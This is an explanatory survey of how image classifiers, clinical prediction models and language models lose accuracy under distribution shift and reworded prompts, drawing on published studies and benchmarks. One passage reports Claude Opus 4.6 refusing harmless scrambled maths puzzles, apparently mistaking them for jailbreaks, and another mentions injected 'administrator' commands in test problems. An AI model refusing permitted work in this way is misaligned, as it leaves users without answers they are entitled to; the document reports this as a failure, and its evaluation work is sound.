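In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes but *p*(*x* | *y*) does not. When winter ends, fewer patients have pneumonia, but ill lungs look the same. The network catches the same share of ill patients as before, but a smaller share of its alarms are right. Suppose it flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of well ones. If 300 in 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 79% of its alarms are right. If only 10 in 1,000 are ill, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 8% are right. Anyone who knows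 the new illness rate can correct the network's probabilities without retraining it, by multiplying the odds it gives by the ratio of the new odds of illness to the old. A scan that it correctly rated at 50% under the old rate should get about 2% under the new one.

In concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same scan now has a different correct answer. For example, the hospital might once have counted a patient as having pneumonia whenever a radiologist said so, and now require a laboratory test as well. A network can't learn the new rule from old scans, however many there are, so people have to supply new labels. A radiologist who hadn't heard about the rule would get these cases wrong too, so concept shift alone is a doubtful example of brittleness.

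A new hospital usually differs from the one that supplied the training data in its machines, patients and record-keeping all at once, so it can be hard to work out which difference caused a model to fail.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a developer might pool scans from 1,000 patients at hospital A, 300 of whom have pneumonia, with scans from 1,000 patients at hospital B, 10 of whom do. If each hospital's machine leaves faint traces on its images, the classifier could learn to recognise only those traces. It would then give every scan from A a high pneumonia score and every scan from B a low one.

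Medical researchers usually grade a classifier by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1.00. The pooled scans contain 310 ill patients and 1,690 well ones, which makes 523,900 pairs. The classifier ranks a pair correctly if the ill patient is from A and the well one from B (297,000 pairs), and it ties if both are from the same hospital (219,900 pairs). Its AUC is therefore

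(297,000 + ½ × 219,900) / 523,900 ≈ 0.78

The classifier achieves this respectable score without using any information about the lungs. Within either hospital, it gives every scan the same score, so its AUC is 0.50. A random test set from the pooled scans would not expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this problem using 158,323 real chest X-rays. The scans came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2% showed pneumonia), the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (1.2%), and an Indiana network (1.0%). They trained neural networks on scans from Mount Sinai, the NIH or both, and measured the AUC on new patients from each of the three sources.

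| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. The network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 when the test pooled scans from the two hospitals, far above its score at either one alone. A pooled test includes pairs of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a well one from the NIH, which a network can rank correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The team also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

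The table suggests that much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana comes from an inflated starting figure, though Zech and colleagues present it as a failure to generalise. The network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, and it did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network did. Indiana also had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its AUCs are uncertain by 0.07 or more in either direction.

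A further experiment isolated the effect of differences in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals. The team drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and fixed the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on new scans from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on the two hospitals' pooled scans but no higher in Indiana.

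During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams said their networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, pointed out that several of these teams had taken their images of ill patients from one collection and their images of well patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, however trivial, therefore separated ill from well perfectly. DeGrave et al. rebuilt a typical network using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and over 112,000 negative images from the NIH. It lost half of its predictive performance on scans from Valencia, Spain.

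To find out what the network relied on, they took one positive and one negative image and swapped the small markers that show the body's left or right side. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. They also checked for concept shift, because scientific papers tend to print scans with obvious disease, whereas the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had clear lungs. The gap remained when they counted only Spanish patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

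Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues note that a network can detect a patient's sex from X-rays taken at almost any hospital. If more men than women have the disease at both the original and the new hospital, a network that relies on sex will also pass the test at the new hospital. Simpler networks did no better. The published version of the work, as described in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, was an audit of hundreds of models in which changes to the data mattered much more than changes to the network's design.

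### New photographs of the same things

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested ordinary image classifiers on a new version of the ImageNet test set. They took pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used, and hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check them under the same instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and chance could account for only about one point of that.

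Recht and colleagues concluded that the networks lost accuracy because the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. If the cause had been a decade of competition tuning the networks to the old test, the newest networks, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy. But they lost slightly less than the older ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

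A judgement about which pictures are clear enough to include in a test set can change the best score by ten points. Whether that is brittleness depends on how much harder people find the new pictures. A score of 83% measures a network's accuracy on photographs that somebody selected in a particular way, and claims that networks had matched people on ImageNet depended on that selection.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately shows household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Pictures of chairs on the web mostly show an upright chair on a floor, so a network can use the floor and the angle as clues. Networks did 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other tests. The team found gaps of 15% for background, 20% for rotation and 15% for viewpoint, as quoted in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). People recognise a chair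 lying on its side, so the networks' drop in performance fits the definition of brittleness well.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) objected that the test mixes up recognizing a single object with picking one out of a scene. The networks had learned from pictures of single objects, but many ObjectNet photographs show cluttered scenes, and a network that names the lamp beside the labeled chair is marked wrong. The paper suggests that this alone might explain the drop in accuracy. It probably explains some of the drop, but it doesn't easily explain why accuracy differs between rotated and upright objects, because both appear in the same kind of clutter.

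### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on the same data often fail in different ways, even though they could all find the same shortcut. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other data. The equation *a* + *b* = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because it has many solutions and gives no basis for choosing one.

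Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs with the same program, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

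They found similar differences in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of the last phase of training. The versions' performance varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The predicted probabilities of two versions matched actual disease rates almost equally well on the familiar cameras, but one version was clearly less reliable than the other on the new camera. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but the extra variation was larger than such a small sample would easily explain.

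Accuracy varied little between copies compared with the average drop. All 50 classifiers did badly on pixelated photographs, and all scored close to 25.9% on ObjectNet, so underspecification can't be the main reason for those failures. Underspecification matters more when some copies work in a new setting and others don't, because a developer could then choose a good one, but only with test data from that setting.

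Tissue slides are an extreme example. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to find breast-cancer cells on slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital, where the staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on slides from the new one. The variation remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, so the random seed was only part of the cause.

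### Better models usually do better under shift too

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to deep networks, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data. They rescaled both accuracies with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. After rescaling, the points fell close to a straight line, except on the tissue slides. On the remade ImageNet test, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models.

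The pattern also held for some changes that happen in practice. The team trained 162 models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, scoring each model only on the region of the world where it did worst. The line accounted for 98.4% of the variation. For animal photographs taken by automatic cameras in new locations, it accounted for 88.1% among networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 53.6% among the others. The pattern did not hold for some kinds of artificial noise, just as it had not held for the tissue slides.

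Higher scores on a standard test have regularly carried over to new data, which is good evidence that networks were not mainly learning the quirks of each test. But accuracy is usually much lower on the new data. Every network that Recht and colleagues listed lost accuracy on the new photographs, even though the ranking barely changed. A buyer who knows only the standard test scores of two models can guess which will do better in a new place, but has to collect some labelled data there to learn how well either will do.

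Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, are enough to cause this. Roughly, a model that fits the wrong labels has to give weight to irrelevant features. Those weights do little harm while the features behave as before, but the errors can add up when the features change. They also proved a lower bound on the error for a linear classifier, so the effect is not just an accident of one dataset. Hospital data may be especially prone to it, since doctors disagree about diagnoses and scans carry traces of the machine that produced them.

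### Robustness or wider coverage

Networks that learn from very broad collections of images have lost less accuracy under distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier that had first trained on 300 million images. It beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ImageNet, 86.2% to 75.9%, and by 26 points on ObjectNet, 52.0% to 25.9%. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures from the web with their captions. It did better than any earlier model on the usual shift tests for ImageNet classifiers.

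CLIP may be robust because it learned features that work in unfamiliar conditions, or because the web images it trained on were so varied that the conditions were not unfamiliar. For a network trained on thousands of pencil sketches of dogs, another such sketch is not a distribution shift.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the simplest form of the coverage explanation, that CLIP does well under distribution shift because its training data include near-copies of the test images. The researchers removed from a CLIP-style training set every image that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images did, then trained new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still did far better under shift than ImageNet-trained networks with the same accuracy on unshifted images, so near-copies do not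 explain CLIP's advantage.

A broader form of the explanation is still possible. Even without the closest matches, a web collection has a far greater variety of sketches, odd angles and strange backgrounds than ImageNet, and a network could learn from that variety which features to ignore. The two explanations then overlap, since learning what to ignore from many examples is a fair description of robustness. They still differ for conditions that the collection lacks. Developers can add examples of past failures, but a robotaxi will eventually encounter a scene that they didn't think to collect.

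Broad training did not always help in the study by Miller and colleagues either. On the satellite images, networks first trained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as the others. Their extra training raised both scores but did not narrow the gap.

Current models that read images were trained on much more data than CLIP. If the straight-line pattern holds for them, they should lose less accuracy on ObjectNet or the remade ImageNet than the networks of 2019 did, but this prediction is based on older models. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a test differs from the data a current model was trained on.

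### Outside tests of medical systems

A hospital can't infer from a trend across thousands of models whether one product will work on its own patients. The reliable way to find out is external validation, a test on data from a place or period not used in training. Results vary widely. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, a network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger, more recent set of scans, taken after vaccination and disease severity had changed. By contrast, a network for children's X-rays scored higher on outside images than on those from its own study. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* attributes the higher score to the labels, because the doctors who read the outside images agreed with each other more often. A score at a new site therefore depends on the quality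 of the labels there as well as on the network.

One of the most closely studied products is a program from Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to American hospitals. The program estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. The original version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements much like the linear cat-and-dog classifier described earlier, and its successor combines many decision trees. Neither is a deep network, but both were trained on data from past patients, so they face the same kinds of shift.

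In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the original version of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities apply, and ignored scores from after treatment had begun. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. The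 comparison therefore overstates how badly the program coped with unfamiliar patients, although a warning that arrives after treatment has begun is of little use to a doctor.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the original version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the program did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

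Epic released the successor to its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, the study set the alert threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
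|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site. The original, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score threshold performs differently across sites. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, largely because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, as in the label-shift example.

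All four health systems had also adjusted the program to their own past patients before switching it on, so the results show that it can work well after such adjustment, but not how well it would work without any. The results also exclude some of the hardest cases. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the program cannot give reliable scores that early.

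Staff still have to sort the alerts. Across the four systems, the program produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health-care organisations still relied on the original.

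## Changes of wording that leave the question the same

People ask language models the same question in many ways, sometimes with typing errors, odd spacing or irrelevant detail. Someone who can answer one version can normally answer the others. Researchers test whether a model can too by making meaning-preserving changes, which leave the correct answer and the information needed to reach it intact. A large drop in accuracy on the altered questions counts as brittleness only if the changes did preserve the meaning, and in several well-known tests they did not.

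### How researchers build and check the tests

Researchers usually start with a benchmark, a published set of questions with known answers. They alter each question, give the model both versions separately and compare the scores. The hard part is making sure an alteration hasn't changed the answer.

In formal logic, researchers can guarantee that a change of wording leaves the question the same. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave models lists of statements such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Ben is on the Red team" and asked whether all of them could be true together. Shuffling the statements or renaming the people cannot affect the answer, and a standard algorithm can confirm the answer. The guarantee no longer held when a language model retold the statements as short stories, so a second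 step extracted the logic from each story and compared it with the original. About 95% of the statements passed at the first attempt, and the team fell back on a fixed sentence pattern for 3.3%.

Ordinary questions have no formula to compare against, so researchers often use one language model to rewrite a question and another to judge the result. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) generated 5,673 altered versions of school mathematics problems this way, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 (21%) of them. This suggests that checking is necessary, but a language model may not be the right checker, since it may overlook the same things as the models under test.

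The choice of score also matters, because a change in accuracy can hide how many answers "flip" from right to wrong. If a rewording turns ten right answers in a hundred into wrong ones and eight wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but 10% of the answers have flipped. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) counted flips after changing the names in mathematics problems or rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars". Three small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) flipped on 28.8% to 45.1% of 677 problems.

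The changes are plainly harmless, but the highest flip rate, 45.1% for Mistral 7B, is hard to accept as it stands. A flip requires a right answer to the original problem, so the model must have solved at least 45.1% of the originals. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured a later version of Mistral 7B at only 39.7% on unaltered problems from the same benchmark. Different prompts might explain the discrepancy, but someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 45.1% figure.

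### Formats and templates in 2023 and 2024

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of a prompt, such as its capitalization, spacing and the separators between its parts. Golsefid reports that accuracy on a single task moved by up to 76 points. This is a clear example of brittleness, because no competent reader would answer differently if "Question:" became "QUESTION -". However, the 76-point change is the worst case among many tasks and formats, and the models tested are now several generations old.

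*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Each template can generate many versions of a problem, which helps to expose a model that has memorised the original. Models did worse when the numbers changed. But changing the numbers does not preserve the meaning of the problem, since it produces a new answer and sometimes harder arithmetic. A person who can do the original should still manage the new version, so a large drop in accuracy would still count as brittleness.

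Another version of the test added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a baker makes 40 rolls on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and 5 of Tuesday's rolls are smaller than usual. How many rolls did the baker make? The answer is still 70, but a model that uses every number may subtract 5. According to Golsefid, adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Some people would make the same mistake, though, because pupils learn to expect every number in a school problem to have a purpose.

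### Brittlebench

The broadest recent test comes from Meta and two universities. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. They made four kinds of change:

- changes to words, such as typing errors, missing small words, extra spaces, and words run together or split;
- padding, with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt;
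- additions, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement;
- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

For each kind of change, they report the drop in accuracy under the most harmful version, averaged over the six benchmarks. These are some of the results, in percentage points.

| Model | Words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
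| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

The last column averages worst cases, so it overstates how much a typical change lowers the score. Padding with spaces or line breaks even raised Claude's score by a point or more. Paraphrasing, the change most like the ordinary differences in how users write, had little effect on any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues point out that when a language model rewrites a question, it may also make the question easier by tidying the language.

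Putting quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%. Random guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options. A model that scores lower than that has probably stopped giving its answers in a form the scoring program can read, rather than lost knowledge, but this is still a real failure for anyone building software on it.

#### Whether the questions stayed the same

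Three experts and a GPT-5 judge checked the four riskiest changes: typing errors, missing small words, merged words and split words. The judge found lost or altered information in 5 of 2,400 questions, so the paper reports 99.8% as preserved. The failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where a split or missing word changed the logic.

The judge and the experts agreed in 94% of cases. If that figure refers to the same yes-or-no judgement, the experts must have thought that most of the other 6% of questions were damaged, because the judge flagged almost nothing. Such damage could account for a noticeable part of a drop of 6 to 9 points.

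The default setting also gives each word a 50% chance of getting a typing error, a far higher rate than in most people's messages. Readers can often decipher such text, but Romanou and colleagues did not measure how many questions people got wrong when reading it.

In an additional test on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, the rewording clearly changed the task. Word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the model copied broken words such as "numbe r" into its program, which then would not run. Exact spelling and spacing are part of the meaning of code, and the checks on meaning covered only the multiple-choice questions. The models still failed, since a human programmer would have repaired the spelling.

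#### Splitting the variance

A model's answers vary because some questions are harder than others and because the wording of a question can tip the result. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the wording. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

The first term measures how much the average score differs between questions, and represents difficulty. The second measures how much the score on a single question varies between wordings, averaged over the questions. Suppose a model answers four questions in two wordings each.

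| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234. The last column averages 0.25/4 = 0.0625. Wording therefore accounts for 0.0625/0.234, or 27%, of the variance, and difficulty accounts for the rest.

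Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. A large share of the variance can correspond to a small change in accuracy. If a model answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly in both of two wordings, and the other two correctly only in the first, its accuracy falls from 100% to 98%. Few users would notice that drop, but wording accounts for 51% of the variance because there is so little variance of any other kind.

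Guessing also raises the share of variance attributed to wording. A model that doesn't know the answer and guesses afresh each time it sees a question will often be right in one wording and wrong in another. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these benchmarks, so they now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. That is plausible for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but GPQA consists of very hard science questions, and guessing by the weaker models seems at least as likely an explanation there.

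#### Rankings and limits

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure makes the rankings look less stable than they were, because it counts any alteration, including a swap between two neighbours with nearly equal scores. One such swap among six models still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. When models answered without worked examples, the average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most of the changes, but between 0.63 and 0.67 when the padding was quotation marks or line breaks. That is low enough to mislead a buyer who compares models on one format. The ranking of image classifiers on the remade ImageNet test was much more stable.

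Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from the variation between identical runs, and they treat the share due to wording as an upper limit. They also ran GPT-5 only at its minimal reasoning setting. It scored 74.0% on the unaltered questions, below the much less prominent Qwen3 32B at 81.5%, so its result in the table is weak evidence of how GPT-5 performs at higher reasoning settings.

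Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy overall but gave little extra protection against damaged wording. Three kinds of word-level damage lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points when it answered directly and by 2.4 points when it first wrote out its reasoning. Both drops are small for text so badly mangled. They are not comparable with those in the table, because this analysis left out answers that the program couldn't read and gave large benchmarks more weight.

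### Typing errors and wrong numbers

Zhu and colleagues altered the text less but found larger losses. They changed one character in 10% of the words, either replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapping it with the next character. Across four benchmarks, keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score from 90.8% to 81.5%. With high reasoning effort, the score fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

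One possible explanation for the harm done by misspellings is that models read text as tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelled one breaks into several unusual fragments, which carry less meaning and draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. This explanation is supported by the finding that filler such as "um" and "you know" lengthened the prompt but did almost no harm. Other results fit this explanation less well. Errors typical of scanned documents produced more fragments than typing errors did but left accuracy almost unchanged. In a controlled comparison of 500 mathematics problems, swapped letters also did less harm than padding of the same length.

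Part of the loss has a simpler explanation, which is that an error in a numeral can change the problem. If "48" becomes "84", a model that correctly solves the problem as typed gets a different answer and is marked wrong. When a swap hit a numeral, four open-weight models got 77% of the problems they had previously answered correctly wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody could recover the original number from the altered text. They present this as a limit on repair, but it also means that such errors do not preserve meaning, and that a careful person would be marked wrong for the same reason.

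The 33% is still high, and accuracy also fell where numerals matter less. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations, keyboard errors cut Qwen3.5 9B from 89.2% to 72.5%. That looks like genuine brittleness, and simple remedies did not reliably fix it. A spell-checker recovered at most 30% of the accuracy Llama 3.1 8B had lost, and in some cases it lowered accuracy further. When the researchers had the model repair the text itself, its accuracy on a reading test fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote passages that the questions depended on.

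### Problems that a model must decode first

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses much stranger changes. It transforms the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Some are mild, such as inserting "not not" before an adjective. Others reverse the letters in each word, alternate the characters of two different problems, or write the text down one column of a grid and up the next. Where a transformation needs explaining, the prompt gives the rule and tells the model to decode the problem before solving it.

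GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The two open-weight models with reported averages lost about half, 53% for Nemotron 7B and 47% for Qwen3 30B. All the models did fairly well with changed words, and the open-weight models did worst on scrambled characters. When the text was in a grid and ran back and forth along the rows, Gemini scored 99% and Qwen3 16%. When it ran up and down the columns, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen3 about 1%.

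Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as a jailbreak. The refusals are not evidence that the model reasons badly about mathematics, but they are still failures, because the user gets no answer to a harmless puzzle that a person would not have refused.

Golikov and colleagues say that the transformations do not alter the difficulty of the problems and that decoding is trivial for a person with pen and paper. The mathematics is the same, and a program can reverse every transformation exactly. But the model must now decode the text before it can solve the problem, and the decoding is long. A person separating several hundred interleaved characters would need patience and might well make mistakes, and the researchers did not test any people. They also counted an answer as wrong if it reached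 a limit of 32,000 tokens. Nemotron 7B used an average of 27,000 tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle, and got none of them right.

To remove the decoding step, they gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last. All the open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. This is good evidence that long prior work interferes with later reasoning, but it concerns the task's length rather than its wording. The main benchmark tests whether a model can follow an awkward decoding rule and then do mathematics. GPT-5.4 and Gemini largely can, so it is hard to argue that their mathematics depends on problems being written in the usual way.

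### Graded changes in school mathematics

Golsefid took the 100 problems from which *GSM-Symbolic* was built and altered them at up to five levels of severity. The scores below, out of 1, measure accuracy on the altered problems, with more weight on those whose text changed most. The first row gives unweighted accuracy on the original problems.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
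|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Rewording | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typing noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Layout | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Longer background | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The first five kinds of change, including the irrelevant sentences that had caused errors in earlier models, barely affected the two stronger models. GPT-4o mini lost over 20 points when extra text was added to the problem, while the small Phi-4-mini handled extra text but not typing noise. A model's size or general ability therefore doesn't determine which changes will worsen its performance.

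All four models did worse with conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion of the wrong operation to a supposed command from an administrator. Golsefid counts the answer to the original problem as correct, which is reasonable if the command comes from a stranger, as in a prompt injection. But if it comes from the user, a helpful assistant might be right to follow it, so the question has arguably changed.

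Another set of alterations deliberately made the problems unanswerable. The models usually detected when a necessary number was missing. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, three of them flagged it in only 7% to 8% of cases and mostly calculated an answer in the rest. This fault is closer to overconfidence than to brittleness, because these alterations change the correct response. It also causes much of the steep fall in Golsefid's overall accuracy curve at the highest level of severity, so that curve is a poor measure of how models handle rewording.

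These problems are easy, and a model that solves 98% of them can solve harder ones. Also, only language models checked that the rewording preserved each question's meaning. Even so, the results contradict the idea that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash depend on familiar phrasing to solve school mathematics problems.

### Medical questions with altered options

Claims that a model performs like a doctor are often based on medical exams. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions from one such benchmark and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that this was now the right choice, 68 questions remained. All six models became less accurate, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. The drops were smallest for DeepSeek-R1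 and o3-mini, the two models that reason at length before answering.

The patient and the medicine are the same in both versions, but the task differs slightly. A candidate can answer the original by picking the option that fits best, whereas the altered version requires being sure that every remaining option is wrong, even though one may be a defensible second choice. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, and their scores on the same questions would show how much of the drop is brittleness. Still, the drop suggests that the weaker models had often recognised a familiar answer without working it out. Each of the 68 questions is worth about 1.5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

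*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, went further by testing models on medical questions that come with images. One of its tests reordered the answer options, which leaves the question the same, so any consistent drop in accuracy is brittleness. Another withheld the image, and models still answered many questions correctly that should have required it, which is worrying because they lacked the necessary information. A further test replaced the image with one that matched a different option, and accuracy fell. The correct answer had changed, so a model that kept the old answer had not used the image properly.

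The last two tests deliberately change the meaning to check for shortcuts, such as a link between the wording of the options and the right answer, which a model can exploit without examining the image. A model that uses such a shortcut might pass every rewording test, because its answer would stay the same however the question was phrased.

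## Success on average and success every time

A model can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong a minute later. This variation matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. For example, an agent that handles refunds usually gets one attempt per customer.

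Capability is what a system can do on at least some attempts under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does those things, including when conditions change. An average success rate combines both in a single number.

### Two agents that score 80%

Suppose two agents attempt the same set of tasks, trying each task five times, and both succeed on 80% of all attempts. The first always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest. The second has an 80% chance of solving any task, independently on each attempt.

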